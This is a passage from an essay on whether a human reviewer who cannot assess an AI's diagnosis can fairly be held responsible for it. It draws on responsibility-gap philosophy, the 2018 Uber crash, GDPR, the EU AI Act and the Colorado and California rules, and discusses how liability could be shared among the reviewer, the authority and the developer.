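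The test would need about 1,200 people per letter, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a complete loss of the reviewer's benefit. This assumes that the reviewer normally adds 0.25 points and that ratings vary as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed when they checked their own study's sensitivity. Chen and colleagues recruited more than 4,800 people.

A fifth letter could say that the physician couldn't judge the recording but had confirmed that it was the driver's, had checked whether his medication could have distorted it, and could suspend the decision if the driver objected. If people rated that letter as highly as C, the authority could tell drivers the truth about the review without losing their acceptance.

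## Whether someone who cannot assess a case can be answerable for it

A driver who learns that no physician could judge his brain recording may accept the procedure but still want to know who will answer for the diagnosis if it is wrong. The obvious candidate is the physician who signed it. Accountability, one of the nine roles a reviewer may fill, means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. It is doubtful whether this is fair to a physician who could not tell if the diagnosis was right.

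### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing.

The physician has some control, because she can refuse to sign. But if she has to choose between "epilepsy" and "no epilepsy" and can't tell which is true, she has no more control over whether the authority gets the right answer than someone calling a coin toss has over whether they win.

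She falls even further short on knowledge. She knows she is ending a man's driving career on an AI's advice, and she may know how often the AI is right about such cases. But she doesn't know whether it is right about him, and she couldn't find out by working harder. Ignorance normally excuses people only when it isn't their own fault. A physician who reads the whole file and still can't interpret the recording therefore has a good excuse, unlike one who misses a warning on page two because she didn't open the file.

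The physician can still be responsible for other things. She should notice if the recording belongs to another patient, and she shouldn't write "reviewed and approved" if she couldn't review it. If she freely took a post knowing she couldn't do the work, she also bears some responsibility for what followed, much as a driver who sets off half asleep is responsible for a crash after he nods off. But if she checked what she could and said what she couldn't check, it is hard to see why she should answer for the wrong diagnosis itself.

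### Blaming nobody, or the nearest person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the same conditions to the people who make and operate machines that learn. A manufacturer can answer for an ordinary machine because it designed the machine's behaviour. When a machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

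This argument is more convincing for a single mistake than for a policy. An authority that relies on an AI for 400 hard cases, knowing it gets 60% of them right, can expect about 160 wrong decisions. It can't tell in advance which ones will be wrong, but whoever decided to rely on the AI knew the error rate and had control over whether to use it.

Adding a reviewer can misplace blame, even though it seems to close the gap by ensuring that a person approved the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame even if they had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

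A common example is the fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber test car. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe how the system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the minimum time a person needs to react. Investigators also found a poor safety culture at Uber, but only the operator faced criminal liability.

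She bore some blame because she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. Had she been watching the road, she might have seen the pedestrian herself. Blaming the physician who reviews the driver's diagnosis would be harder to justify, because the physician has no comparable way to notice an error by paying attention.

### Ministers and company directors

People accept liability for things they can't inspect. A transport minister may resign over an accident caused by a cracked rail she had never heard of, and company directors approve accounts that cover thousands of transactions they never saw. Nobody could run a large organisation if people could be answerable only for what they had personally checked.

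Three things help make these arrangements fair. Those held answerable have power over the system, since the minister can order inspections, replace the head of the rail agency or close the line. They have resources, since directors can hire auditors and the company can buy insurance. They are also free to refuse, since ministers and directors chose their positions and can usually afford to resign.

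A typical reviewer has much less of all three. She can't change the model or its confidence threshold. She may have no budget for a second laboratory test, and her employer may treat a refusal to sign as a failure to do her job. An authority could make her position fairer by letting her order the test, suspend the system and decline to rule without penalty. But her job would then be closer to that of the official who chose the system, who already has most of these powers.

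The comparison with ministers also gives more support for expecting a person to explain a failure, and perhaps lose her post, than for making her pay for it. Ministers who resign don't normally compensate the victims out of their own pockets.

### Three kinds of human involvement

How much a reviewer can answer for also depends on where she enters the process. Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements using a concept from the theory of computation, the *oracle machine*, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. They call a question a "real query" if different answers could lead to different final outputs, not counting an emergency stop.

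| Arrangement | Real queries | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the process | She takes the suggested route or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and her answer is the output | She picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | She answers questions about her trip, and may end up taking the train |

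In computing terms, an endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question that the person must be able to answer. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine can keep asking questions, so the same person can help solve a wider range of problems. A physician who can't say whether a driver has epilepsy may be able to answer twenty smaller questions about his history. No person could manage a single choice among 1,048,576 options, although it is formally almost the same as answering twenty yes-or-no questions that the designers fixed in advance.

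Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems and steer the result. But it also makes mistakes harder to trace, since the person's answers change what the AI does next and the AI's questions change how the person sees the case. With an endpoint action, the decision is plainly the person's. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their argument doesn't establish that, because their formal definitions don't measure responsibility or how well anyone can explain a result. With a complete log, an investigator could sometimes rerun the process with one answer changed, but still wouldn't know how the person would have answered the later questions.

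It may be unfair to blame someone for a decision even when it is easy to trace the decision to them. The physician is easiest to blame when she makes a single choice at the end, which is also when she has seen least of how the AI reached its recommendation. Her choice counts as an endpoint action if it can change the result, even if she doesn't know what to answer, so tossing a coin between two diagnoses would count. Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the reviewer solely liable under any of the three arrangements unless she acted maliciously or was seriously negligent.

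### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might add a nominal reviewer to get around this rule.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Chiodo and colleagues see the case as trivial monitoring that looked like an endpoint action, because the person at the lender considered only the score. European guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

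If a physician can only follow the AI, Article 22 probably still applies to the decision. The authority would then need to rely on an exception, such as a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the people affected. Under the other exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent, people can demand human intervention. In the hardest cases, the person who intervenes may be no better able to judge.

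Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026).

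A reviewer can interpret an output correctly without being able to verify it. A physician who knows that the AI is wrong in four out of ten similar cases understands the output well enough to treat it with caution. On that reading, a reviewer could meet much of Article 14 even in the hardest cases. But under the article, oversight should also aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Chiodo and colleagues point out that a reviewer might have to be superhuman to do that. Still, the duties in both laws fall mainly on the organisations that build and use the systems, not on the reviewer.

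### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in saying what evidence would show that a person really made a decision. Its new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers AI tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those about jobs, housing and health care. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November.

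Suppose a Colorado bus company is deciding whether to hire the driver, and its medical adviser sees the AI's diagnosis before recommending against it. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted rules, under which the state presumes that the diagnosis influenced the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

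That list might not have included expertise. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked in August for comments on two versions of the list, and only one mentioned the decision-maker's "subject matter understanding". Because the adopted list includes expertise, a company whose adviser can't read brain recordings will struggle to show that she reached her own view of them.

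If the company can't rebut the presumption, the law covers its tool, and the company must tell a rejected driver within 30 days what part the AI played. The driver can also ask for a human review. The presumption doesn't make the adviser liable or prove that anyone discriminated. Business groups still objected to it, and Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower version on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final, and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

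California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, have a similar test. A decision involves a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The GDPR, California's rules and Colorado's presumption all assume that a real human decision-maker is competent. If the reviewer isn't competent, it is harder for the organisation to claim that a person made the decision, which seems right for cases that nobody can judge.

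Colorado's right to a human review after a rejection is more of a problem. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the statute requires the reviewer to be trained, to consider the primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. Staney reports that the adopted rules also forbid AI from assisting in the review. The ban protects the reviewer's independence in ordinary cases, but when a case is too hard for an unaided person, it rules out a second model's critique or a debate, so she has to assess a recording she can't read without help.

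The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), offered some ways around this. A company would have to provide a review only as far as was commercially reasonable, which depended partly on whether qualified reviewers were available. In some cases, the reviewer could check only whether the system had worked as intended. In one example, a shop's system denies a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and doesn't have to re-examine the underlying evidence.

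But under the same draft, a company would break the rules if it couldn't accurately explain the main reasons for the AI's influence on a decision. A bus company that relied on a pattern nobody could describe might be in breach no matter how careful its reviewer was. The rule is based on the assumption that somebody can explain the AI's advice, and it makes the company responsible when nobody can.

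### Who should pay for a mistake

These laws leave open whether the reviewer could face an ordinary negligence claim, a familiar risk for doctors. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with an accepted standard of care. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once AI is demonstrably better at diagnosis, that standard will require doctors to use it, and that the pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine could eventually become overwhelming. They wanted to change the liability rules to keep doctors meaningfully involved. Until the standard changes, some doctors may feel the opposite pressure, because following unusual advice from an AI means departing from accepted practice.

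A court might also look at the AI's overall record, although the AI is much less reliable on escalated cases. In the earlier example of 400 escalated cases, reviewers who overrode the AI only in the 100 cases they understood would correct 32 of its mistakes and introduce 12 new ones. Suppose a reviewer must pay £100,000 for each wrong override but nothing for approving a wrong recommendation. The 12 wrong overrides would cost the reviewers £1.2 million, so they would have a strong reason to approve everything, even though that would leave 20 more people with a wrong decision.

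Suppose the authority pays £100,000 for every wrong decision, whoever made it. In the 100 cases the reviewers understand, it would pay £4 million if the AI decided alone and £2 million if the reviewers decided. In the other 300, where the reviewers are only guessing, it would pay £12 million with the AI and £15 million with the reviewers. The authority would therefore save money by having reviewers decide only the cases they understand.

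The authority also has power and resources that the physician lacks, since it chose the system and can test it, insure against its mistakes or stop using it. But its incentives depend on which mistakes people can discover, and a crash is much easier to notice than a healthy driver who wrongly lost his licence. If the authority pays mostly for crashes, it may suspend too many people. It would also need good records of what the AI advised, because reviewers often leave the AI out of their own explanations.

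Only the developer can fix the model, and it may see the same mistake across many customers. But it didn't decide to use the model on bus drivers or to act on low-confidence diagnoses. In discrimination cases, Colorado divides liability between the developer and the customer. According to Finnegan, each pays according to its share of the fault, and a developer can be liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* adds that contract terms shifting liability for a party's own discriminatory conduct are void. A large developer therefore can't make a small customer pay the developer's share. These provisions wouldn't help a driver whose diagnosis was wrong but not discriminatory.

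Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases how to handle mistakes that nobody can trace to one party. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, often couldn't prove which employer had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so one responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Dividing liability this way would be harder with AI, because there is no measure comparable to years of exposure for how much the model, the threshold and the physician each contributed.

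Parliament changed the asbestos rule later that year so that a mesothelioma victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. A similar rule may suit the driver better. He could claim the full amount from the authority without first working out what went wrong inside the system, and the authority could recover a share from the developer if the model was at fault. The physician would have to answer for overlooking a mislabelled recording or claiming a review she hadn't carried out, but not for missing a pattern that no physician can see.
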